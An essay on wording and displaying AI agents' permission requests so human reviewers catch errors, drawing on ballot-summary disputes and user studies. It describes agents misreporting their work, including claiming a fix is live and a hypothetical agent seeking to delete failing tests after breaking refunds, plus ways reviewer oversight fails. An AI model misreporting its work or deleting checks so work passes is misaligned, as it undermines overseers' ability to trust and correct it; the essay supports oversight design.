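*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 278 people. Participants rated four products on a five-point scale after seeing the seller's description, and again after each of two further texts, a set of customer reviews and Amazon's AI-written summary. The researchers had edited the summary by hand into a positive and a negative version that covered the same features. Some participants saw the summary before the reviews and others saw it afterwards.

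The researchers' estimates imply the following average changes in attitude, in points on the five-point scale and in the direction of the summary:

| | Summary shown before the reviews | Summary shown after the reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Negative summary** | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| **Positive summary** | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Positive and negative summaries both had about twice as much influence when people read them first. Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary, so they could still change an opinion the summary had created. Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product, which left less room for improvement.

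The two versions of each summary made opposite claims, so the experiment measured the influence of content as well as tone. Its result about order still matters for approval requests, where the agent's summary usually comes first and may be all that the reviewer reads. Participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. A builder therefore can't tell whether a summary is slanted by asking reviewers if it influenced them.

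Instructions to the model may not solve the problem. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce changes of tone and other faults, and none worked across all the models and tasks. One method made the model less likely to use negative words. It would be a poor choice for an agent's summary, since a reviewer may need to see words like "failed" and "deleted".

### Four rules for the wording

The experiments don't provide a neutral wording, but they do suggest which choices are most likely to steer a reviewer.

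An agent should state the effect of an action before its aim. The ballot phrases "Protect Marriage" and Utah's "strengthen the initiative process" both describe an aim, and voters can't learn from either what would change. Similarly, "Free up disk space" could mean deleting temporary files or deleting the only backup. The evidence for this rule is indirect, since the two titles that Hastings and Cann tested also differed in emotional force. The rule is still justified because a reviewer who sees only the aim has to guess the effect.

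The summary should also give quantities, and more than one where a single number could still frame the result. If it mentions the 388 customer records the agent copied, it should also mention the 12 it failed to copy. If the action would change an existing limit or setting, the summary should give both the old value and the new one. The Pennsylvania question on judges' retirement left out the old value. "Raise the spending limit to $5,000" reads very differently if the current limit is $50.

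An agent should replace words of approval like "safe", "clean" or "minor" with the finding behind them, such as "all 225 tests passed", or leave them out if there is no such finding. It should treat words of alarm the same way, especially because the negative summaries had the stronger influence in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The summary should still include unwelcome facts that the reviewer needs, such as "I can't undo this", but let the reviewer judge from those facts whether the action is "extremely dangerous". The Fresno result suggests that this rule may help less when reviewers already know the arguments, but it takes almost no effort to follow.

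Finally, the summary should state what happens if the reviewer refuses. Barber and colleagues' results suggest that people's choices depend partly on what they take the existing situation to be. In the Danish experiment, a description of losses could push uninformed voters in either direction, so this wording needs care. A request that mentions only the harm from delay favours approval, and one that mentions only the risks of the action favours refusal. If both choices have real drawbacks, the summary should give both. Often, refusing leaves everything as it is while the agent looks for another way, and then the summary only has to say so.

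Suppose some failing tests are holding up the release of a new version of an online shop, and the agent wants to remove them. It might write:

> To keep the release on track, I'll safely clean up some unreliable tests.

Under the four rules, the sentence becomes:

> I want to delete 14 of the 212 tests, which would leave refunds untested. If you refuse, all 212 stay and the release waits until the 14 pass.

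The new sentence is about twice as long. It replaces "clean up" with "delete" and tells the reviewer how many tests there are, which part of the shop they cover and the downside of each choice. It also drops "unreliable", since the tests may be failing because refunds don't work. A developer who knows that the shop won't offer refunds until next year might still approve the deletion.

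## Choosing who writes the summary and who can contest it

In the online shop example, the agent that would delete the tests also writes the request for permission. It could follow all four wording rules and still leave out something it had overlooked. A builder can have another author write the request, let someone object to it, or do both.

### Four possible authors

The agent has the most information about the work, including the user's instructions and its own reasoning, and it can write a summary with almost no extra computation. But it carries its mistakes into the summary. If it has wrongly concluded that a fix is live, it will report that the fix is live. Yang and colleagues pointed out that its training may also favour reports that sound finished.

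A separate model that reads only the action log doesn't rely on the agent's conclusions. If the copying command printed 12 errors, the model can report them regardless of how the agent interpreted them. But without the user's instructions, it has no basis for reporting that the agent never moved the order histories, so it needs those instructions as well as the log. Even then, it may miss a risk that appears only in the agent's reasoning. Running a second model over a long log also adds cost and delay.

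A fixed template is cheaper to run. Ordinary software copies values from the log into set fields, such as the number of records in the old database, the number in the new one and the date of the last backup. The software has no goal that could bias the summary, and it can't round 388 up to 400. But a template covers only what its designer expected. In the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues describe, it would correctly show that the agent is asking to send report.csv to the auditor, but not that the file contains raw invoice rows. Someone also has to design and maintain a template for each kind of action, so templates make sense mainly for common actions like payments and deletions.

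A person can know things that are in neither the log nor the instructions, for example that the payroll team still uses the old database. But reading a session of 59 actions would take more than three minutes at the pace of the volunteers who read full logs for Hossain and colleagues, and the person would still have to write the summary. A person can also have a stake in the decision, like a manager who has promised customers a release date.

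### Missouri's abortion measures

An author who had no part in the work isn't necessarily neutral. In 2023, Missouri's secretary of state, Jay Ashcroft, had to summarise a citizens' initiative to restore abortion rights. Ashcroft opposed abortion, and he warned in his summary of "dangerous, unregulated, and unrestricted abortions, from conception to live birth". A state appeals court rewrote the summary because every version of the initiative allowed some regulation.

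Ashcroft's office also wrote the text that polling places display to explain what a yes or no vote would do. It said the amendment would protect abortion "at any time of a pregnancy" and prohibit any regulation. In 2024 Judge Cotton Walker threw this text out and wrote a new one, according to ABC News' *Missouri judge says abortion-rights measure summary penned by GOP official is misleading*. Walker borrowed much of the wording from the appeals court. The new text said the amendment would remove the state's abortion ban but allow restrictions after fetal viability, when a fetus could probably survive outside the womb. The amendment passed by 52% to 48%, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri voters to decide on overturning abortion rights amendment*.

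Ashcroft was independent of the amendment's sponsors, but he wrote a summary slanted against it. A second model could be biased in the same way if its builder rewards it only for finding fault with the first.

In May 2025, the Legislature proposed another amendment to repeal the one voters had just passed. It would allow abortions only in medical emergencies, for fetal anomalies, and in cases of rape or incest up to 12 weeks of pregnancy. It would also ban gender transition treatment for minors.

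This time the measure's sponsors wrote the summary, which asked voters whether to guarantee access to care for emergencies and miscarriages, "ensure women's safety during abortions", ensure parental consent, and allow abortions in the listed cases. The remaining points were about accurate medical information and protecting children from gender transition. The summary did not tell voters that they already had a broader right to abortion and would lose it.

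Anna Fitz-James, a doctor, sued, and in September Judge Daniel Green ruled that the summary had to disclose the repeal. Green couldn't rewrite it at once, because a new state law gave the secretary of state, by then Denny Hoskins, three chances to revise a faulty summary before a judge could do so, as KCUR's *Missouri Supreme Court strikes down law on ballot language* (2026) explains. The table shows the line about the 2024 amendment in each version.

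| Date | Author | Wording about the 2024 amendment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Legislature | None | Green ordered Hoskins to revise it |
| September 26 | Hoskins | "Amend Article I, section 36, approved in 2024" | Green sent it back |
| October 2 | Hoskins | "Repeal Article I, section 36, approved in 2024" | Green approved it, but the appeals court rejected it |
| December 4 | Appeals court | "Repeal the 2024 voter-approved Amendment providing reproductive healthcare rights", with abortion until viability named as one of them | Officials printed it on the ballot |

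### Why the revised summary still failed

Missouri Secretary of State Denny Hoskins' second revision of the summary changed little except "amend" to "repeal". In *Anna Fitz-James v. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, et al* (2025), Judge Janet Sutton of the Missouri Court of Appeals found faults in four of the revision's five lines.

The line about the repeal came fourth, although the repeal was the measure's main purpose, and it cited a section number that would mean nothing to most voters. The same line used the word "allow" for abortions after rape or in emergencies. Voters could have taken this to mean new access, but the 2024 amendment already protected those abortions and the new measure would narrow the right. The line also left out the 12-week limit.

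According to another line of the summary, the measure would guarantee women's medical care, but it only stopped the state from interfering with access to certain care, which the constitution already protected. The promise to ensure women's safety referred to a section that let legislators regulate abortion, but the summary didn't mention regulation. The phrase "sex-change procedures" suggested a narrower ban than the actual one, which covered hormones and puberty blockers as well as surgery.

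Hoskins had introduced some of these faults while revising the summary. The Legislature had used the measure's own term, "gender transition", and had promised "access to care", which was closer to the measure than a guarantee of the care itself. But Hoskins also improved the summary by replacing the loaded phrase "protect children from" with the plainer "prohibit".

Green had objected to one omission, and Hoskins dealt with it. An agent may well respond to criticism the same way. If a reviewer points out that 12 records are missing, the agent can add the number and leave in an untested claim that the website works. The reviewer therefore has to check the whole revised summary, including sentences that were fine the first time.

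Hoskins' first version of the polling-place text also said that a no vote "will not amend the Missouri Constitution to allow abortion" in emergencies and the other listed cases. This was literally true, but a reader could easily conclude that voting no would leave those abortions illegal. The court's version said that a no vote would keep the 2024 amendment and leave abortion available through fetal viability.

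An agent can make the same mistake when it describes the result of a refusal. "If you refuse, I won't create a backup" sounds worrying, but the result is much less worrying if last night's backup already exists.

### Rewriting the summary or sending it back

The state wanted the appeals court to give Hoskins a third attempt. Sutton answered that the law allowed repeated attempts only in the lower court. Time was also short, because the law required the whole case to end within 180 days and 154 had passed by the hearing. The judges wrote the new text themselves and issued it the next day.

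Three weeks passed between Green's first ruling, which sent the summary back, and the approval of a new text, which then failed on appeal. The court's rewrite ended the dispute over the wording, and the official title in the Missouri Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Measures* matches the court's version.

One argument for returning a summary to its author is that the author knows what the ballot measure is meant to do. *Missouri judge strikes down ballot summary for anti-abortion measure* (Lieb, 2025) reports that Brian Seitz, a state representative who championed the amendment, said a simple wording change would be fine because "we do want the Missouri voters to know what they are voting on". Attorney General Catherine Hanaway objected to the appeals court's rewrite. She argued that legislators, the secretary and the lower court had worked together on fair language and that there was "no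 legitimate reason to displace it", according to Sun Times News' *Attorney General Hanaway issues statement on HJR 73's advance to 2026 ballot*.

The judges' text also has weaknesses. Its second line still begins with "Allow abortions", and only the line above it shows that access would shrink. The text also includes the prohibition on gender transition procedures for minors without mentioning that state law already barred them, as Lieb had reported. The amendment would have put that ban in the constitution, but some voters may have thought the ban was new.

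In February 2026, Green used a simpler remedy on a different measure, ordering the removal of three lines that advertised rules already in state law, such as a ban on foreign campaign contributions (Hancock, 2026, *Judge strips 'ballot candy' from plan*). Deleting a misleading line is quick and leaves little room for new mistakes, but it can't add a missing fact.

By then the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the law that gave the secretary three attempts. The justices objected to how legislators had passed it, because the bill had grown far beyond its original purpose. They didn't rule on whether repeated attempts produce good summaries. A week later, the appeals court rewrote another of Hoskins' summaries, for a measure about public money for private schools, according to 680 KFEQ's *Missouri appeals court rejects Secretary of State's ballot language*.

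In November 2026, Missourians rejected the repeal on a ballot that used the court's wording (ABC News, *Missouri voters reject anti-abortion rights amendment, reaffirming 'reproductive freedom'*, 2026). We can't attribute the result to the wording, because a majority had voted for abortion rights two years earlier and nobody voted on the earlier summaries. Voters also made it harder for lawmakers to overturn measures passed by citizens (Spoerre, *Missourians rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they're not giving up yet*, 2026). The measure on that subject, Amendment 6, also proposed to let courts revise ballot summaries. Hoskins had tried to keep it off the ballot, but the state's supreme court overruled the decision (Keller, *Missouri voters will decide limits on lawmakers rewriting ballot measures*, 2026).

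A sensible policy for agents is to give the original author one attempt to fix a narrow fault, such as a missing number that the agent can find in seconds. If the summary obscured the main effect of the action, or the first correction fails, a different author should write the next version from the user's instructions and the log. An agent can redraft much faster than a government office, so repeated attempts mainly use up the reviewer's attention. After three drafts, a tired reviewer may accept the fourth just because it is better than the third.

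### Who can object

The courts could correct Missouri's summary in time because Fitz-James was able to challenge it long before the vote. The people an agent's action affects usually can't challenge the summary before the action is approved. In the database example, 12 customers could lose their accounts, and none of them will see the permission prompt.

A builder can give part of that role to someone inside the organisation. For example, before an agent deletes customer data, the software could send the request to whoever is responsible for those customers and hold the deletion until that person replies. The process needs a deadline, as Missouri's did, and a rule for what happens if nobody replies in time. If the action can't be undone, it is safer to treat no reply as a refusal.

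The person who objects shouldn't automatically get to write the replacement, because an objector can be right about a fault and still prefer wording that favours one side. Fitz-James first argued that the summary had to use "repeal", then asked the appeals court to change "repeal" to "eliminate". Sutton kept "repeal" because it was accurate.

### Oregon's citizen panels

Oregon has tried leaving the official ballot title unchanged and adding a second text. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen voters, chosen at random to resemble the state's population, study one ballot measure for several days. They question campaigners from both sides and independent experts, then write a one-page statement with their main findings and the best reasons for and against the measure. The state prints this statement in the pamphlet it mails to voters.

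Legislators authorised a trial in 2009 and made the review permanent in 2011. In 2010, one of the first panels examined a measure to impose long mandatory sentences on repeat sex offenders and jail terms on repeat drunk drivers. The panel warned in its statement that the 25-year minimum could also apply to offenders aged 15 to 17, which few voters would have guessed from a description of the measure's purpose. The panel opposed the measure by 21 votes to 3, but voters passed it with about 57% of the vote.

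*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) found that people who read the panel's statement knew more about the sentencing measure and were less inclined to support it. *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* (Már and Gastil, 2020) found that statements from later reviews improved readers' knowledge even when the facts were unwelcome to their side. This matters for approvals because a reviewer who wants the task finished may not want to hear about a problem.

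These experiments showed people the statement directly, but a pamphlet can't ensure that voters read it. In surveys a few years after the first review, only about half of Oregon's voters had heard of the panels. A builder can solve this more easily than a state by showing the second text on the same screen as the approval button. It is also hard to tell which part of the review makes it useful. The panel's members have no stake in the result, hear both sides, and spend days on the subject. A model that drafts reasons for and against in ten seconds copies the format without those days of study.

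A panel of 24 people who meet for five days takes 120 person-days of work, which is too much for any single permission prompt. But a company could hold a much smaller review once for each type of high-stakes action and use the findings to design a template for those requests. For example, people who handle customer accounts could decide what every request to delete customer data must include.

### Critics and opposing arguments

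Researchers have also tested whether a second model can help a person judge the first model's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise another model's code. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's criticism to a person's in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

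That result supports giving criticism to reviewers who can check it, but it doesn't show that criticism helps reviewers who can't read code. They may find an invented bug as plausible as a real one, and the easiest response is to trust whichever text is worded more confidently.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge factual claims about Covid-19 after talking either to a single AI adviser or to two advisers that argued opposite sides. Those who heard both sides were about ten percentage points more accurate. The benefit was larger for people who began with mainstream views about the disease than for sceptics.

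The participants only had to decide whether a claim was true, and each claim had a known answer. A reviewer with a queue of requests has less patience for a debate. Some requests also depend on what the user wants. Two models can argue at length about whether "old branches" includes the ones on the shared server, when one question to the user would settle it.

A critic can also share the author's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of many models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, unrelated mistakes would match only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a critic from another company may therefore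 help less than a builder hopes.

Two models can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading evidence. In the case where a health check succeeded on an old version of a service, a critic that saw only the line reporting success would probably have agreed that the fix was live. Giving the critic different evidence, such as the version number the agent was supposed to release, may help more than giving the same evidence to a different model.

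A second author's usefulness depends on how many of the first author's mistakes it finds. By that measure, Anthropic's testers added very little to the automatic check.

### When a second text is worth its cost

A second summary or a written objection pays for itself when

p × c × L > k

Here p is the chance that the first summary hides a material fault, and c is the chance that the second text reveals the fault and the reviewer acts on it. L is the loss that acting on the fault would prevent, and k is the cost of the second text, including the reviewer's time and any false alarms.

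Suppose one request in 20 has a hidden fault and the second text would lead the reviewer to stop 40% of those, or 2% of all requests (p × c = 0.02). The model costs $1 to run, and two minutes of a developer's time cost $3. One request in ten also produces a false alarm that takes 15 minutes to clear up, which adds $2.25 per request on average. The total is $6.25, so the second text is worth having if a bad approval would cost more than about $310. That would justify using it when an agent asks to delete the customer database, but not when it asks to clear a folder of temporary files.

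These figures are invented, and most builders won't know their own p or c at first. Until they do, a simpler rule is to ask for a second text when the user can't undo the action, when it affects people outside the conversation, or when it gives the agent lasting access to something sensitive. They can skip the second text if the reviewer can see the result directly and reverse it in a minute or two.

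The type of text an approver needs depends on what could be wrong. After a long session, the main danger is that the agent has left out or misreported something it did, so a separate model should write its own summary from the instructions and the log before it sees the agent's version. If everyone agrees on the facts but is unsure whether to go ahead, a short objection is more useful than a second summary. In both cases, a template can supply the basic figures for common actions.

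The objection should identify a specific fact or an unanswered question in at most three sentences. If the second model finds neither, it should be allowed not to object. If it has to object every time, reviewers will soon learn to ignore it. The screen also shouldn't present a lack of objections as proof that the action is safe, because the second model may have missed the same thing as the agent.

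If the two texts disagree about a fact, the software should hold the action until someone checks the log. Otherwise the reviewer may believe the version that lets the work continue.

In the online shop example, the agent's request admits that deleting the 14 tests would leave refunds untested. A second model reads the log and adds:

> All 14 tests passed this morning. They began to fail after the agent changed the payment code, so refunds may be broken.

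The developer now has a reason to refuse and ask the agent to look at its own change first.

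## Showing evidence so that a reviewer can find errors

The developer in the online shop example still has to decide whether the second model is right about the refund tests. The log contains the results from before and after the agent changed the payment code, but hundreds of lines may separate them. A better display could put them side by side. In experiments with displays that bring evidence together, people usually check an agent's work faster, but they don't clearly find more errors, and they can become more confident in the wrong answers they accept.

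### What people miss in an ordinary display

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The pizza order with the missing side dish came from the first study, in which people used the standard version of Magentic-UI. One side of the screen lists the agent's plan, its actions and short summaries of them, and the other shows the live browser and keeps screenshots of earlier pages.

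Another task in that study was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three arrived at the correct answer.

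The answer also depended on details the question left open. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekends only. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. One found out because Magentic-UI asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted such default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so stricter marking could not have improved the results.

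Some participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. The participants had three tasks running at once, which made each one harder to follow, but most wanted to use an agent that way, leaving it to work and reviewing the result later.

### Steps, citations or requirements

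For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification, with underlined words that open screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 6.5 minutes |
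| Specification | What a correct answer requires, and what the agent assumed | 15 of 23 (65%) | 8.7 minutes |

People recognised nearly all the correct answers with every display, so the displays differed mainly in how well they helped people spot wrong ones. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the results for the flowchart and the specification differ by only six judgements. People also used each display on different tasks, so the errors in the flowchart tasks may have been harder to find.

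The participants' explanations make the result more believable. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said this was because the agent's process had seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have worked in a similar way.

The aquarium task shows why that is a poor test. A flowchart might show the agent opening the ticket page, looking up the prices, multiplying by four and comparing the total with the cost of the passes. A careful person would take the same steps, but the agent made an error in the second one by estimating a youth price it couldn't find. A list of requirements would put the youth price on its own line, giving the reader a reason to ask where it came from.

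But people also struggled when a display separated the result from the work. One participant complained that the specification broke up the context. Participants went back to the agent's full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Asked which display would best support checking, participants narrowly favored the full Magentic-UI screen because of its detail, even though it was the least popular overall.

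### Faster checking, but no more errors found

The display in the third study combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement and assumption linked to the text and screenshots behind it. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red X meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

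The published percentages and averages imply that people judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary display (73%) and 37 of 48 with the new one (77%). The confidence ratings run from 1 to 7.

| What people did | Ordinary display | Average confidence | New display | Average confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted a correct answer | 22 of 24 | 5.05 | 24 of 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 of 24 | 3.54 | 13 of 24 | 4.23 |
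| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 of 24 | 3.64 | 11 of 24 | 4.82 |

People caught no more wrong answers with the new display than with the ordinary one. Accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary display. When they caught an error, it took them 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less confident than people who accepted a correct one, so a company could have asked for a second review whenever confidence was low. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so that check would no longer work.

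The researchers report these changes as Hedges' g, an effect size that divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values, then corrects for small samples. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose by 1.18 points and the typical spread was 1.34 points, which gives 0.88 before the correction and about 0.85 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.85 means that the average rating with the new display is higher than about 80% of the ratings with the ordinary one.

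The effect on accuracy was 0.18, and the effect on the time people took to catch an error was −0.65, meaning less time. All three estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true effects that fit the data, are 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence, −1.54 to 0.12 for time and −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy. The rise in confidence could therefore be negligible or very large, there may be no time saving, and the display could make people somewhat less accurate or much more accurate. A study would need about 1,700 judgements per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 73% to 77%, and this one had 48.

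A study of twelve people can show how reviewers go wrong but is too small to measure how often, and its findings are more persuasive when another group finds the same pattern. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a display that opens the web pages an agent relied on, with its filters still applied and the relevant text highlighted. The 14 participants reached correct answers about 43 seconds faster than with a standard display of the answer, source links and steps. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of 28 cases with the new display, compared with 11 of 28 with the standard one.

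In both experiments, people knew that their job was to check the answer. Someone using an agent to save time would probably check less.

### Confidence without evidence

The researchers in the third Microsoft study suspect that the green check marks added to the false confidence. They placed the marks by hand but followed the agent's own account. A requirement got a check mark if the agent claimed to have met it, even if the claim was false. The mark looked like the result of a check, but it only repeated the agent's claim. One participant remarked that the system seemed "100% confident". The researchers didn't test the display without the marks.

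People also tended to check whatever was easiest, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. If an agent correctly multiplies an estimated ticket price by four, someone who checks the multiplication will trust the answer more, even though the error is in the estimate.

Plausible plans have a similar effect. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three tasks began with a sound plan and three with a flawed one. Most people trusted the plan in both cases. Their trust matched the plan's quality in 75% to 97% of cases where it started out sound, depending on the task and how much they could intervene, but in only 3% to 27% of cases where it started out flawed.

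Some of the flaws did little harm. The agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting that plan was often reasonable. A task with two currency exchanges is a better test, because the agent never completed it correctly with its plan. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan still trusted it.

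Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. Some people repaired the currency plan, but others damaged sound plans, and editing made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. Letting people step in while the agent was working helped more. In the trip-planning task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and the success rate rose from about 5% to about 22% when people could correct the choice. They may have found it easier to judge a specific itinerary than a plan for choosing one.

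The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models behind current agents. Current models probably make fewer planning mistakes, but their flawed plans may be just as well written. Claude Code users often reject plans, but the plans they reject aren't necessarily the flawed ones.

### Checks that cannot reveal the error

Programmers can test an agent's work by running it, but they have to choose a test that would expose the fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short tasks each and planted defects in some of the code that the agent wrote. Some defects were silent, meaning the code still passed the checks that the programmers had to run before finishing. The researchers had told the programmers that these checks covered only basic functions.

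The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. That is well above the catch rate Anthropic measured for dangerous commands in permission prompts, but these programmers spent several minutes on each task and could run the code. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did something beyond the required check, but often it couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges and ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Programmers produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

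Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so five more minutes of looking wouldn't necessarily have exposed the other defects. Advanced programmers also fixed more of the silent defects than beginners did (57% versus 17%), although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

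Seeing the agent's code fail made programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the code had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is preliminary.

Halfway through, the programmers saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed more silent defects afterwards (51%, up from 28%), but their confidence was no better a guide to whether they had succeeded. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. A company that wants to know whether an approval is reliable will probably learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than how sure they are.

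### What each design choice adds and costs

A display should probably start with the outcome and its requirements, and let the reviewer open the steps behind each one. The main support for this order is the gap between the specification and the flowchart, which added about two minutes to each task. Linking the two may recover that time. In the third Microsoft study, people took 221 seconds per answer with the linked display and 233 with the ordinary one.

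Showing the evidence itself is the best-supported way to save time. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 records of web agents at work and found that a reader needed only about a quarter of the steps to verify the answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations made people less likely to accept a machine's wrong answers, but only when checking took less effort than doing the task themselves. Reviewers should see the evidence without having to look for it. Burnett and Kogan's participants mostly ignored a link to the full text, whereas Zhang's participants used the evidence pages in every task where the display included them.

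The drawback is that someone has to select the evidence. Zhang's team used a model, which missed about 14% of the pages that human readers considered necessary. A reviewer who sees three convincing pages may not think to ask about a fourth. An empty display can also be informative, because it would clearly show that an agent had consulted no web pages. One agent, for example, answered a question about a bar near a museum in Philadelphia from its general knowledge.

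Listing the agent's assumptions addresses a different problem, which is that the user may never have thought about the choice. For the aquarium, the list would include where the family lives and the day of the visit. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised these lists and some used them to find errors, but nobody measured the lists' effect separately. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a side panel that showed 16 people an agent's decisions as it worked. The panel helped them notice gaps in their instructions but increased their mental workload.

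Each assumption takes only a few seconds to read, but a reviewer can miss the one that matters in a long list. An agent should list only the assumptions that could change the decision, starting with the most important. Two participants in the third Microsoft study became suspicious when a list was very short, and they were right to, because an agent can make an assumption without identifying it as one.

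Distinguishing "not found" from "contradicted" adds almost no reading time, and the reviewer needs to respond differently to each. If the agent couldn't find the youth price, someone has to look it up. If the ticket page gives another price, the answer is wrong. The evidence for making this distinction is mostly participants' preferences. One participant praised the specification because it alone showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two displays suggested unjustified confidence. The third study used separate symbols for the two cases but didn't test them separately from its other features.

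A builder can replace green check marks with the source of each detail. If a summary says "Youth price: from the aquarium's ticket page", a reviewer can check the price against that page. If it says "Youth price: not found, so I estimated it", the reviewer can see the error at once. A check mark should appear only when something other than the agent's own claim supports it.

The remaining option is to make reviewers form a judgement before they see the agent's. Researchers call devices like this cognitive forcing functions. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A doctor, for example, might have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In the experiment described in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), they reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people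 liked them less, and they mainly helped those who enjoy demanding thought. However, *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three such devices failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations.

A gentler version is to show reviewers the evidence without the verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with different kinds of help from a fact-checking model. They looked at 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence in its verdict. When people saw only the model's search results and selected quotations, their accuracy on the sentences it had judged correctly rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. On the sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was about the same as without help.

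When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the model was right, reaching 84% to 86%. But they did worse than unaided people where it was wrong, and overall the help made no clear difference. These results are stronger evidence than the studies of agent displays because about 72 people took part in each version, but judging a sentence is simpler than judging an hour of an agent's work. In a later round, after people had become better at the task, the evidence no longer helped, and the version with the model's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all. A company that adopts such a display should test it again once its reviewers have some experience.

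Withholding the verdict takes the most time, because the reviewer has to work out an answer instead of agreeing with one. That would be too slow for dozens of permission prompts a day, but reasonable before an action that nobody can undo. In the database example, the software could ask the reviewer how many customer records the new database should hold, and only then show the agent's report. A reviewer who has just typed 400 is unlikely to overlook a reported count of 388.

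## Testing whether reviewers understand the summary

A reviewer who types 400 has also shown that they know what the migration was meant to achieve. Asking reviewers whether they found the summary clear would take less effort, but people can find a text clear and still misunderstand it.

### Why reviewers' own ratings are not enough

Voters prefer plain-language ballot questions and feel more confident with them that their votes reflect their opinions, according to the Center for Civic Design's *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence*. That is a good reason to use plain language, but it doesn't show that voters understood the questions. In the experiments with evidence displays, people became more confident but didn't clearly catch more errors.

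How easy a text feels to read can also influence the decision. In *Predicting Vote Choice and Election Outcomes from Ballot Wording*, Shulman, Sweitzer and colleagues (2022) asked 120 registered Ohio voters to vote on 40 real ballot measures from other states. Nobody had spent campaign money on these measures, so the participants had probably never heard of them. After voting, they reread each measure and rated how easy it was to process. Measures with more common words felt easier, and people were more likely to support those that felt easier. A second study, with 120 other voters and 24 measures from the 2018 election, found the same pattern.

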